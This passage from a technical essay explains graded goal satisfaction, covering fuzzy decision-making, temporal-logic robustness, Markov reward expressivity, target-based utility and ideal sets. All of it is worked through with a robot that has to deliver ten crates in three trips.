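| 1 | 0 | min(1, 0.95) = 0.95 | min(0.95, 1) = 0.95 | either |

Following the "best" column from the bottom up gives GLL, LGL or LLG, each with a score of 0.95. Scoring all eight sequences would be just as easy, but for 20 trips there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the backward method needs only 420 entries like those in the table (counting seven and eight crates separately). It can treat all histories with the same crate count alike because nothing else about the past affects what comes next.

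GGG also scores 0.95 here because the minimum reflects only the worst step, so garden trips after the first don't lower the score. Multiplying the degrees instead would give 0.95 for one garden trip and about 0.86 for three. Kacprzyk notes that other operations, such as a weighted average, can replace the minimum. He also describes versions with goals for the states along the way, and a version for vague finishing times like "more or less 5 years". That version multiplies the degree to which the final state meets the goal by a degree of preference for stopping at that time.

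### Graded temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A trajectory ordinarily either satisfies or violates a formula. *Signal temporal logic*, a version for measurements that vary over time, also has a graded measure called robustness. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the robustness degree as how far a trajectory can be shifted before the formula's truth value changes. The degree is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

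Finding that distance directly can be hard, so people use a simpler calculation. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), the requirement f(x) ≥ c has a robustness of f(x) − c at each moment. For longer formulas, the standard method takes the minimum of these values for "and" and "always", and the maximum for "or" and "eventually".

The calculated robustness is only an approximation. For example, the formula "x is at least 0 or x is below 0" is true for every x, so no shift could make it false, but at x = 0.1 the calculation gives a robustness of only 0.1.

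For the room that should stay between 65 and 75 degrees, the robustness at each moment is the distance to the nearer limit, negative outside the range, and the day's robustness is the lowest of these values. A room at a constant 70 degrees gets +5. A room that drops to 60 for ten minutes gets −5, and so does a room that stays at 60 all day. Haddawy and Hanks's scoring by stretches of time would give those two rooms different scores.

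If the formula for the robot is "at least 10 crates by the end", LLL has a robustness of −1, and the sequences with one, two and three garden trips have 0, +1 and +2. These values are in crates, not on a scale from 0 to 1, and they have no cap, so a planner that maximises robustness will choose GGG. That makes sense if crates might fall off on the way, but not if the customer has no use for twelve. Another problem is that if a formula mentions both crates and temperatures, the minimum compares a margin in crates with a margin in degrees.

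Robustness has several other versions. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares some that use a different starting measure or replace the ordinary minimum and maximum.

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman developed a logic that scores quality from 0 to 1. It extends *linear temporal logic*, a standard language for checking software, with "quality operators". According to *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016), these can be any functions that take values between 0 and 1 and return a value in the same range, such as the minimum, the product or the average. Ordinary true-or-false logic is the special case that uses only the usual Boolean operators. The operators can give some scenarios priority over others. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) notes that they can also lower the value when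 delays occur.

A designer could score delays with cut-offs, such as 1 for a reply within three steps and 0.5 for a reply within ten. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) objects that this divides the future into a finite number of zones, so a reply after four steps would score no better than one after ten. The paper instead adds operators that discount an event's value according to how long it takes to happen.

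Discounting an "eventually" differs from adding up deliveries, though. Suppose "eventually" takes the best single moment, each moment's degree is the share of the order delivered so far, and the three trips have weights of 1, 1 and 1/2. After two garden trips, the weighted degree is 0.8. The third trip completes the order, but the half weight reduces the degree from 1 to 0.5. The best moment is still after the second trip, so the third adds nothing to the score. In the deadline table, a third garden trip raises the score by 0.2.

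*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) criticizes the logic of quality for not specifying which functions to use, and contrasts it with logics whose degrees are part of the logic itself. In one of these, described in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015), the basic statements are either true or false, and the degrees come from how their truth changes over time. The designer doesn't have to choose numbers, but also can't specify that a late crate is worth half.

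### What an unfinished sequence is worth

An action has no fixed value, yet an agent often has to judge a single action, or part of a sequence, before it knows the rest. With the deadline, choosing a garden trip over a road trip adds 0.10 to the score if it comes first or second and 0.05 if it comes third. With the original crate count, a garden trip after LL raises the final score from 0.9 to 1, but one after GL adds nothing, because a road trip would also have completed the order.

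For an unfinished sequence, the score so far and the best score still reachable can again disagree. These are the figures with the deadline:

| Trips made | Score so far | Best final score still reachable | Loss against the best possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| L | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| GG | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| GL or LG | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| LL | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

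LL has already scored more than G, but it can reach only 0.80, while G can reach 1.00. A customer should prefer G if they expect the robot to carry on, and LL if they expect it to break down now. Two customers who value crates in exactly the same way can therefore disagree only because they expect different things to happen next.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study this problem for programs that learn what people want by asking them to choose between fragments of behaviour. The program has to assume something about how people score a fragment. Marklund and Van Roy compare three assumptions:

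- The *partial return* is the reward collected so far.
- The *cumulative advantage* measures how much the actions lose compared with the best available ones. It corresponds to the last column of the table, with a minus sign.
- The *bootstrapped return* is the reward so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow.

In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step scores −1. One fragment takes a single step to the left edge, and another takes two steps. The single step always has the better partial return, −1 compared with −2. But a person who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer the two steps, while someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right, will prefer the single step.

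Suppose this second person is wrong and the grid doesn't wrap around. A program that models the grid correctly and explains choices by cumulative advantage treats the person as knowing the grid too, so it will infer that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge. The bootstrapped return avoids this mistake by keeping the reward separate from the estimate of future reward. The program can attribute the person's choice to a high estimate at the edge and still learn that only the treasure matters.

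Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under three assumptions. A reward function must capture the person's preferences about complete, endless futures. The person must compare fragments by comparing the futures they imagine following them, and must expect the effects of any fragment to fade in the long run. If a reward and an estimate together reproduce the person's choices between fragments, the reward is then the right one, even if the imagined futures are wrong. Because of the last assumption, the proof doesn't apply directly to a robot with three trips, where a slow first trip permanently lowers the final score.

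A test of the idea used two simulated people who had the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both fragments in a pair ended in the same state, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out. The simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed, so the test doesn't show whether real people choose this way.

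A planner can also use the reachable scores to save work. After GG, the robot will end with at least 0.95, and no sequence that begins with L can score more than 0.90, so the planner can drop four of the eight sequences without working them out. Williamson and Hanks's planning program, PYRRHUS, discards unfinished plans in this way. In their tests, some ways of scoring plans made finding the best plan much easier than finding any plan that met an ordinary goal, while others made it harder.

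McFassel and Shell (2020) show in *Every Action-Based Sensor* that it isn't always possible to give each state a number for how far it is from the goal, even for a plan that is certain to succeed. They define a progress measure as a number for each state that falls with every step of the plan and reaches zero at the goal. One of their plans picks at random between an S-shaped and a Z-shaped route through the same small world. One route goes through region *d* before region *e* and the other goes through *e* before *d*, so each region would need a lower number than the other, which is impossible. They prove that a plan has a progress measure exactly when it contains no such conflict. The conflict disappears if the robot's record of its progress includes which route it chose.

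### What step-by-step rewards can't express

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns to make the total as large as possible, usually giving later rewards less weight. Most methods use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

The robot's deadline score fits this format. The reward on each of the first two trips is 0.3 for L and 0.4 for G. On the third trip, it is 0.15 for L and 0.2 for G. The rewards for the three trips add up to the scores in the deadline table.

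Other goals don't fit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who has to express what she wants as a reward for a learning agent, Bob. She may have in mind a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A ranking can specify preferences that a target such as "reach the goal quickly" leaves open, for example that walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

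Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states with the same two actions in each. Every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. The reward must score the three acceptable policies equally and above the fourth. But if those three score equally, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so the unacceptable policy gets the same score. A reward can express the task if the acceptable policies may have different scores. Alice can give the second action a slightly lower reward in both states, so that the policy that takes it in both scores lowest.

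A similar problem can arise with trajectories. Suppose a customer wants the robot's first two trips to use the same route, and the reward depends only on the trip number and the action. Let the first trip earn *a* for route L and *b* for route G, and the second earn *c* for L and *d* for G. Then LL earns *a* + *c* and GG earns *b* + *d*, while LG earns *a* + *d* and GL earns *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so LL and GG can't both beat LG and GL, whatever the four numbers are.

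In the delivery example this is easy to fix, because the state also includes the crate count. A count of three after the first trip means the robot took the road, so the reward for the second trip can depend on whether it repeats that route. If the state included the whole history, a reward on the last step could express any score for a finite sequence. Abel and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. They give algorithms that check whether a given task in a given environment has a suitable Markov reward and, if it does, find one.

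Later work describes these limits more exactly. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences between policies if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow a utility function to represent preferences between gambles. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is roughly the condition that putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by the discount factor but can't otherwise change it. The preferences of the customer who wants matching routes break this condition, because L is the better second trip after L but the worse one after G. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three narrower classes of task: those with several objectives, those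 that take risk into account, and those that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does.

A practical workaround is to add only as much memory as the goal needs. A *reward machine* is a small device with a fixed number of internal states. It moves between these states as events happen and gives out rewards when it moves. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the machine's state summarises the task's history, so a reward that depends on the past becomes an ordinary Markov reward once the agent can see both the world and the machine. For matching routes, the machine only has to remember whether the last trip was by road or through the garden. For Bellman and Zadeh's rule, it has to remember the lowest degree so far, and the reward at each step can be the change in that number.

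Basic reward machines give fixed rewards, so they can't represent a reward that varies at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out this limit and extends them to handle such rewards. Reward machines also can't count without limit. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) overcome this by using a richer language with its own memory. An order of ten crates doesn't need that language, since eleven internal states are enough to count from zero to ten, but a rule that the robot must bring back as many empty crates as it took out, however many that is, would need it.

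## When the outcome is uncertain

So far the robot has known what each trip would deliver. Suppose now that each garden trip has a 0.3 chance of delivering nothing, independently of the others, while road trips always succeed. There is no deadline. LLG then delivers ten crates with probability 0.7 and six with probability 0.3, so its degree of satisfaction is either 1 or 0.6.

One obvious way to rank sequences like this is by *expected degree*, the average of the possible degrees weighted by their probabilities. For LLG this is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. Another obvious way is by the probability of full attainment, which for LLG is 0.7.

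| Action sequences | Possible degrees (with probabilities) | Expected degree | Probability of full attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 0.9 (1) | 0.90 | 0 |
| LLG, LGL, GLL | 1 (0.7), 0.6 (0.3) | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| LGG, GLG, GGL | 1 (0.49), 0.7 (0.42), 0.3 (0.09) | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| GGG | 1 (0.343), 0.8 (0.441), 0.4 (0.189), 0 (0.027) | 0.77 | 0.34 |

LLL has the highest expected degree but the lowest probability of full attainment. A robot that maximises expected degree therefore stays on the road, while one that maximises the probability of full attainment makes exactly one garden trip. If garden trips failed less than a quarter of the time, LLG would have a higher expected degree than LLL, and both rules would favour one garden trip.

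Ranking by probability has the same fault as the all-or-nothing goal of fetching three library books. If the robot starts GLL and the garden trip fails, it can no longer deliver ten crates, so the rule ranks continuing no higher than stopping.

Haddawy and Hanks compare two plans that the probability rule can't separate, because neither has any chance of fully attaining the goal. The customer in their tomato example wants four tons, and both plans are certain to deliver exactly two. The first plan has a 50% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute of the window and a 50% chance of delivering one in each of the first two minutes. The second has a 40% chance of delivering both in the first minute and a 60% chance of delivering both in the second. On a scale where delivering four tons in the first minute scores 1, the expected degrees are about 0.497 and 0.493, so the first plan is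 slightly better.

But the expected degree is only as reliable as the scale used to calculate it. A customer who assigns a utility of 0.8 to nine crates and 0.6 to six should prefer LLG, which has an expected utility of 0.88, to LLL, which has 0.8.

### When the two rules agree

Haddawy and Hanks ask which preferences would make it right to maximise the probability of a goal. They write the two quantities as

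P(G | plan) = sum of P(c | plan) over the trajectories *c* that end with the goal met

EU(plan) = sum of U(c) × P(c | plan) over all trajectories

and look for utility functions U under which a higher probability always means a higher expected utility, whatever the two plans are. The only ones are functions with two values, a low one for every trajectory that misses the goal and a high one for every trajectory that meets it.

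If utility takes only two values, a high one when the goal G is achieved and a low one when it isn't, expected utility equals the low value plus P(G | plan) times the difference between the two, so it rises exactly when the probability does. But if some failures are better than others, as nine crates are better than six, a plan with a slightly lower chance of success can have the higher expected utility because its failures are milder. The same problem arises if some successes are better than others.

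The result covers all possible plans, so the two rules can still agree on a particular set, as they do here when garden trips rarely fail.

*General agents contain world models* also uses the probability rule to measure competence. It proves that the choices of any sufficiently competent agent reveal an approximate model of its environment, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. An agent counts as competent, with failure rate δ, if it meets each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. For ten crates, the best achievable probability is 0.7. An agent that follows LGG meets the goal with probability 0.49, which is 70% of the best, so its failure rate is 0.3. An agent that follows LLL has a failure rate of 1, as does one that never leaves the depot.

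The proof uses this measure directly. The agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as having an action produce a certain result at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of *k* at which it switches gives an estimate of how likely the result is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, and keeps the same measure of competence.

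A planner that maximises expected degree can also use probabilities to rule out plans. Suppose one plan has at least a chance α of reaching degree *a*, and another has at least a chance β of ending no higher than *b*. The first plan's expected degree is at least α*a*, and the second's is at most β*b* + (1 − β). If α*a* is larger, the planner can drop the second plan. For example, LLL is certain to score 0.9. LGG has a 0.51 chance that at least one garden trip fails, which leaves at most seven crates. Its expected degree is therefore at most 0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49, or about 0.85. Haddawy and Hanks derive a version of this test for goals with deadlines. It works even on unfinished plans, because the bounds hold however the planner completes them.

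### Degrees as chances of meeting an uncertain target

Suppose the customer needs a specific number of crates, but the robot knows only that every number from 1 to 10 is equally likely. Nine crates are enough unless the customer needs ten, so they are enough with probability 0.9. In general, *x* crates are enough if the customer needs *x* or fewer, which has probability *x*/10 for *x* up to 10 and probability 1 for any larger *x*. This probability equals the robot's satisfaction function, including the cap.

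The expected degree of a sequence is then its probability of meeting the unknown target. LLG meets every target if the garden trip succeeds and six out of ten if it fails. Its probability of meeting the unknown target is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, as before.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, show that the same reading works for any utility function that is bounded, continuous and increasing in some quantity such as money. We can rescale such a function to run from 0 to 1. It then has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives, for each *x*, the probability that some random quantity is at most *x*. If we call that quantity the target T, then

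U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

and the expected utility of an uncertain outcome X is P(X ≥ T), provided that T is independent of X. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend this to the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs.

On this reading, the two rules differ only in what they assume about the target. Maximising the probability of full attainment amounts to assuming that the customer certainly needs ten crates, while maximising the expected degree amounts to treating every target from 1 to 10 as equally likely. Suppose the customer needs exactly ten with probability *t*, with the remaining probability spread evenly over 1 to 9. LLL then succeeds with probability 1 − *t*, and LLG with probability 0.7 + 0.2(1 − *t*), so LLG is better once *t* exceeds 1/8. Under the even spread *t* is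 1/10, so a slightly higher probability that the customer needs the full order would change the decision.

Attitudes to risk can also be read as beliefs about the target. If low targets are the most likely, utility rises steeply at first and then flattens out, which economists call risk aversion. If the target is probably close to what the person already has, the utility curve is S-shaped. The person then avoids risk when it comes to gains but takes risks to avoid losses, a pattern that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979.

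The independence condition matters a great deal. Suppose garden trips fail only on wet days, which are 30% of all days. The customer needs 1 to 3 crates on wet days and 4 to 10 on dry ones, with every number in each range equally likely. Over all days, the target is still spread evenly from 1 to 10, but LLG now always delivers enough, because the six crates that arrive on a wet day are more than the customer needs. If the customer instead needs 8 to 10 crates on wet days and 1 to 7 on dry ones, LLG delivers enough only 70% of the time. LLL delivers enough 90% of the time in both cases. Any score based on the number of crates alone is the same in both cases.

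Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investment return that is worth less when inflation is high. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world, or measuring returns after inflation to remove the dependence. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat the chance of beating a benchmark as the general rule and expected utility as the special case where the outcome and benchmark are independent.

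### What the equivalence does not show

A suitable target can always be constructed mathematically, but that doesn't show that anyone has such a target in mind, or that a degree of 0.9 really means a 90% chance that the customer is satisfied. Bordley and LiCalzi say that an agent's choices can't reveal whether it is maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting a target. The customer may know that nine crates are worth nine tenths of the full order and have no hidden target.

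Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target might represent: what the person would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum that the person can't state exactly, or what someone in that person's position could fairly expect. They admit that none fully convinces them, though they find these interpretations more illuminating than the usual account of utility.

Whether there is a real target makes a practical difference if the robot can ask. With a real target spread evenly from 1 to 10, a phone call to the customer would let it use LLL for any number up to nine and LLG for ten. Its chance of delivering enough would rise from 0.90 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. If nine crates are simply worth nine tenths, the call achieves nothing. (The equivalence doesn't cover this case, because a robot that acts on the answer makes its outcome depend on the target.)

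If nobody has asked the customer about gambles, dividing by ten is also no more than an unsupported guess about the target.

Reading a score as a probability sometimes helps when there are several goals. Bordley and LiCalzi note that if success means meeting every separate target, and the targets are independent, the chances multiply. For the school with nine crates and the clinic with three, the product of 0.27 is the chance that both have enough. The minimum of 0.3 is that chance if the two always need the same number, and the equal-weight sum of 0.6 is the chance that one of them, picked at random, has enough. This gives the designer a factual question to ask when choosing between the three formulas.

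But according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, we can't always write a utility with several attributes as a cumulative distribution function, or even in a looser target-based form. For example, suppose that supplying either of two shops alone has a utility of 0.8, supplying both has a utility of 1 and supplying neither has a utility of 0. If these were the chances of meeting both shops' targets, supplying nothing to a shop would meet its target at least 80% of the time. Supplying neither shop would then meet both targets at least 60% of the time, so its utility would have to be at least 0.6, not 0. The looser form can handle this example, because it can require only one shop's target to be met.

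### Why an expected minimum needs memory

Bellman and Zadeh's rule scores a sequence by its lowest degree. They also gave a backward method for uncertain outcomes, but it contains a mistake.

Suppose again that a garden trip meets the battery constraint to degree 0.95. LLG then scores 0.95 if the trip succeeds and 0.6 if it fails, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845. Bellman and Zadeh's method first averages the final degrees, which gives 0.88, and then takes the lower of 0.95 and 0.88, which is 0.88. This is too high because the average counts a successful trip as 1 instead of 0.95. If garden trips failed only 20% of the time, the method would score LLG at 0.92 and rank it above LLL, although LLG's true expected score of 0.88 is below LLL's 0.90.

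Sums and products don't cause this problem. Adding a fixed number to every outcome and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then adding the number. The same is true of multiplying by a fixed number, but not of taking the minimum.

Iwamoto and Fujita (1995), in *Stochastic Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, published a corrected method, and Iwamoto and Sniedovich (1998), in *Sequential Decision Making in Fuzzy Environment*, also proposed a correction. The corrected method carries along the lowest degree so far, written λ, as part of the state:

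v<sub>t</sub>(x, λ) = max over u of the sum over y of p(y | x, u) × v<sub>t+1</sub>(y, min(λ, C<sub>t</sub>(u)))

v<sub>N</sub>(x, λ) = min(λ, G(x))

Here *x* is the current state, *u* the action, C<sub>t</sub>(u) the degree to which that action meets its constraint, and p(y | x, u) the probability that the next state is *y*. The calculation takes the minimum along each possible course of events and averages only at the end. λ starts at 1.

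The planner needs λ because the best action can depend on it. Suppose the last step offers a choice between a certain 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0.4. If λ is 1, the gamble is better because its expected score is 0.7. If an earlier step scored only 0.6, λ is 0.6 and a final degree of 1 counts as only 0.6. The gamble's expected score is then 0.5, so the certain option is better.

The error is tiny in Bellman and Zadeh's two-step example. From the first of the three states, their method gives 0.798, while the true best value is 0.795. The difference comes from a branch with probability 0.1, in which the action meets its constraint to degree 0.6 and leads to a final degree of 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.3 with probability 0.1. The expected minimum of the two degrees is 0.57, but their method gives 0.6.

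Iwamoto, Tsurusaki and Fujita, in *Conditional Decision-Making in Fuzzy Environment*, then showed that the old method finds the best plan if the score at each step is the lower of two numbers, the degree for the current action and the average of what is still to come. This is a coherent objective, but it isn't the expected score of the whole sequence.

The probability of reaching a set level is easier to work out. Ueno and Iwamoto's *Optimization of threshold memberships over fuzzy decision process* maximises the chance that the lowest degree is at least some threshold. The simple backward method works here because the lowest degree reaches the threshold only if every degree does, so the planner can rule out any action that falls short and ignore the past. With sums, the planner can ignore the past when maximising the expected total, but not when maximising the chance of reaching a given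 total, because that chance depends on how much has already accumulated.

### A fixed bonus for reaching the goal

Planners often pursue a binary goal at some cost, without being certain of reaching it. A common approach, the dual criterion, maximises the probability of success first and uses cost only to break ties. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate the drawback with a person who can cross a river by swimming, at some risk of being swept into a waterfall, or by walking 10,000 metres to a bridge. The dual criterion always selects the bridge, because only the bridge makes success certain. They prove that the criterion can trade an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability, so an agent that can always make success slightly more likely has no reason to stop.

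Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), gives each history the utility

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't

where C is the total cost, u is a bounded function that falls as the cost rises, and K is a fixed bonus. If K is larger than the whole range of u, any success is better than any failure, however much the success costs.

This still leaves room for trade-offs between policies. Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1, and one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at an expected cost of 1,000, while another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. With a bonus of 10, the first is worth at least 0.90 × 10 = 9. The second could be worth up to 0.89 × 11 = 9.79 if its successes have almost no cost and its failures get the worst cost score, 0, so it may win. Once the bonus exceeds 89, the first policy wins whatever the costs. No single bonus can guarantee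 that the policy more likely to succeed wins in every problem, because the two probabilities of success can be arbitrarily close.

With GUBS, the agent also has to keep track of its accumulated cost. Because u is bounded, it can't fall at a constant rate forever, so how much one more unit of cost lowers u depends on the total so far. Freire and Delgado therefore add the accumulated cost to the state. The agent then receives the change in u as its reward at each step, and K for reaching the goal.

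Their goals are binary, but we can add the same kind of bonus to a graded score. If the robot receives its degree of satisfaction plus K for a complete order, LLL is worth 0.9 and LLG 0.88 + 0.7K, so LLG is better whenever K is above 1/35. If we rescale the scores so that a complete order scores 1, a bonus of 1/35 gives nine crates a score of 0.875. In terms of targets, this corresponds to a 1/8 chance that the customer needs exactly ten crates, the same tipping point as before.

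## The ideal state as a target

A bonus for a complete order singles out the ideal set, the outcomes with the highest score. For a satisfaction function S and a collection X of states, the ideal set consists of

every *x* in X such that S(x) ≥ S(y) for all *y* in X

The same definition works for action sequences if X is a collection of sequences.

When the score uses the original crate count, the ideal states are those with at least ten crates delivered. Seven of the robot's eight sequences end in an ideal state, but they produce only three different final states (10, 11 and 12 crates). With the deadline, the final state no longer determines the score, so the ideal set has to consist of sequences, and GGG is the only one in it.

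What counts as ideal also depends on which options X includes. Under the stricter deadline rule, which gives no value to crates beyond the tenth, a perfect delivery would bring all ten crates on the first two trips and score 1. The robot can bring at most eight by then, and its best sequences, GGG and GGL, both score 0.90. If somebody locks the garden gate, LLL is the only sequence left, so it becomes the ideal one with a score of 0.75.

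When outcomes are uncertain, the best sequence may never lead to an ideal state. If garden trips fail three times in ten and there is no deadline, LLL has the highest expected degree, but it always ends with nine crates.

*Ideal agent*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the structure of agents, lists other possible meanings of "ideal" for a process that moves the world up an ordering of preferences. The process might only have to end at the top. A robot that finds nine crates already delivered and adds the last one would meet this standard despite doing little. The process might instead have to start at the bottom and end at the top, or do so in the shortest possible time. Or it might have to achieve more than any other process in some class.

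### When no state is best

One of the robot's eight sequences must be ideal because a finite collection always contains a highest score, but an infinite collection may not.

One reason is that the score may rise without limit. Valentini describes this possibility for justice in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*. A utilitarian might hold that a society becomes more just as its total welfare increases, in which case it could always be more just. On other views, justice has a cut-off point beyond which it makes no sense to speak of more justice.

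Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are bounded, but they may approach a limit without reaching it. If a customer scores *n* crates as n/(n + 1), ten crates score about 0.91 and a hundred about 0.99, but no number of crates scores 1. Dovetail compares this to the rational numbers below pi, which have no greatest member. Similarly, there may be no best agent among those that a computer could run, even if we can define an ideal agent that no computer could run.

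An agent can do very badly when its objective has no maximum. Suppose a cheese scores n/(n + 1) if its owner eats it on day *n*, and 0 if she never eats it. Waiting one more day always raises the score she can get, but if she always waits, she gets 0. She can instead look for a day that scores within 0.01 of the limit, 1, deliberately accepting less than the ideal.

If the score is continuous and the options form a closed and bounded set, at least one option has the highest score. The cheese example doesn't meet this condition because the set of possible days is unbounded.

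A ranking without numbers can lack a best option even when there are only a few options. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice* (2008), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen notes that pairwise comparisons are guaranteed to identify a best option only if the ranking compares every pair, is transitive (if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*) and covers a finite set of options. If the robot can supply either the school or the clinic, and nobody has ranked one above the other, neither choice is best.

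### When almost everything is ideal

An ideal set can also be too large to be very useful. The robot's goal covers only crates, and each yes-or-no feature of the world that the goal omits doubles the number of ideal states. Ten such features turn one ideal state into 1,024. Some of these states may be bad because the objective omits something that matters.

The same happens with sequences when the goal is easy. If the robot had 20 trips to deliver its ten crates, all 1,048,576 sequences would be ideal, and knowing the ideal set would not help it choose a route.

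### Targets that a system returns to

The size of the target also matters in some attempts to define optimisation as a physical process. On one definition, an optimising system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to one in a smaller set, the *target configuration set*. It must also do so despite disturbances along the way.

A team of builders with a blueprint and materials is an example, because they rebuild a wall if someone removes it. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is another, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. Balls rolling on a billiard table don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

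Whether ten crates is a target in this sense depends on how the robot works. Suppose it begins GLL, and someone takes one of the four crates after the first trip. The robot will finish with nine if it sticks to its list, but if it plans again, it can replace one of the road trips with a garden trip and finish with ten. By replanning, it can also recover from the loss of two crates, by making two garden trips, but not from the loss of three. Its basin of attraction after the first trip therefore includes losses of up to two crates.

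This kind of target needn't be ideal by anyone's standards. A metal bar with one hot end tends towards an even temperature whether or not anyone wants it to. Conversely, someone may want a pencil to stay balanced on its point, but the slightest disturbance will knock it over.

Defining a "small" target set is also hard. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting elements doesn't work for comparing the target with the basin (the set of starting states) when both are infinite. A square-root program might start from any positive number and end somewhere near the root, but there are as many numbers near the root as positive numbers. Comparing lengths instead of counting would help here, but any such measure depends on how we describe the system. If we add meaningless variables that the program always resets to zero, we can make the basin as large as we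 like while the target stays the same size.

### The ideal point

Multi-criteria optimisation, the study of choices with several competing objectives, uses a target called the *ideal point*, which combines the best value on each criterion taken separately. This target is usually out of reach.

Suppose the robot's owner wants a high deadline score and few garden trips. GGG has no shortfall from a perfect deadline score, and LLL makes no garden trips. The ideal point therefore has no shortfall and no garden trips, which no sequence achieves. A common way to choose is to find the sequence nearest to the ideal point, for example with

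distance = (1 − deadline score) + w × (garden trips / 3)

where *w* is the weight on the garden.

| Action sequences | Shortfall | Garden trips | Distance if w = 1 | Distance if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| GGL | 0.05 | 2 | 0.717 | 0.183 |
| GLG, LGG | 0.10 | 2 | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| GLL, LGL | 0.15 | 1 | 0.483 | 0.217 |
| LLG | 0.20 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.267 |
| LLL | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

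GGG is nearest for weights below 0.15, GGL for weights between 0.15 and 0.3, and LLL for weights above 0.3. For example, GGL is at a distance of about 0.183 when the weight is 0.2, and LLL is at a distance of 0.25 when the weight is 1.

GLL and LGL are nearest to the ideal state only at a weight of exactly 0.3, and only in a tie, although no other sequence is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. GLL and LGL do better if distance is the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. At a weight of 0.5, LLL still has the smallest sum, but its larger term is 0.25, compared with about 0.167 for GLL and LGL.

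The effect of equal weights also depends on how each quantity is scaled. The formula divides garden trips by three, the most the robot can make, but it doesn't divide the shortfall by its largest value, 0.25. If we do that, the shortfall of LLL becomes 1, and GGL is nearest even with a weight of 1.

*Goal programming*, which dates from 1955, replaces the ideal point with target values that people choose, then minimizes the unwanted deviations from them. If the targets are too easy, it can return a needlessly bad option. Suppose the targets are a deadline score of at least 0.80 and at most one garden trip. LLG meets both, so the method ranks it equal to GLL, which scores 0.85 with the same number of garden trips.

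### Best worlds

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses an ideal set of worlds to define what someone ought to do. A "world" is a complete way things could go, much like a trajectory. In the standard version, something is obligatory if it is true in all the best worlds, and permitted if it is true in at least one.

If the best worlds are the robot's seven sequences that are ideal by crate count, then delivering at least ten crates is obligatory. Driving through the garden at least once is also obligatory, because all seven include a garden trip. Using the road is permitted but not obligatory. If the deadline also counts, GGG is the only best world, so the robot must take the garden route on every trip.

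The definition fails when there are no best worlds, because everything is trivially true in all members of an empty set. Everything then becomes obligatory, including delivering nothing. One repair is to call something obligatory if some world where it is true is better than every world where it is false. If more crates are always better, it is then obligatory to deliver at least 100, at least 1,000, and so on. The robot can fulfil any one of these obligations, but not all of them together.

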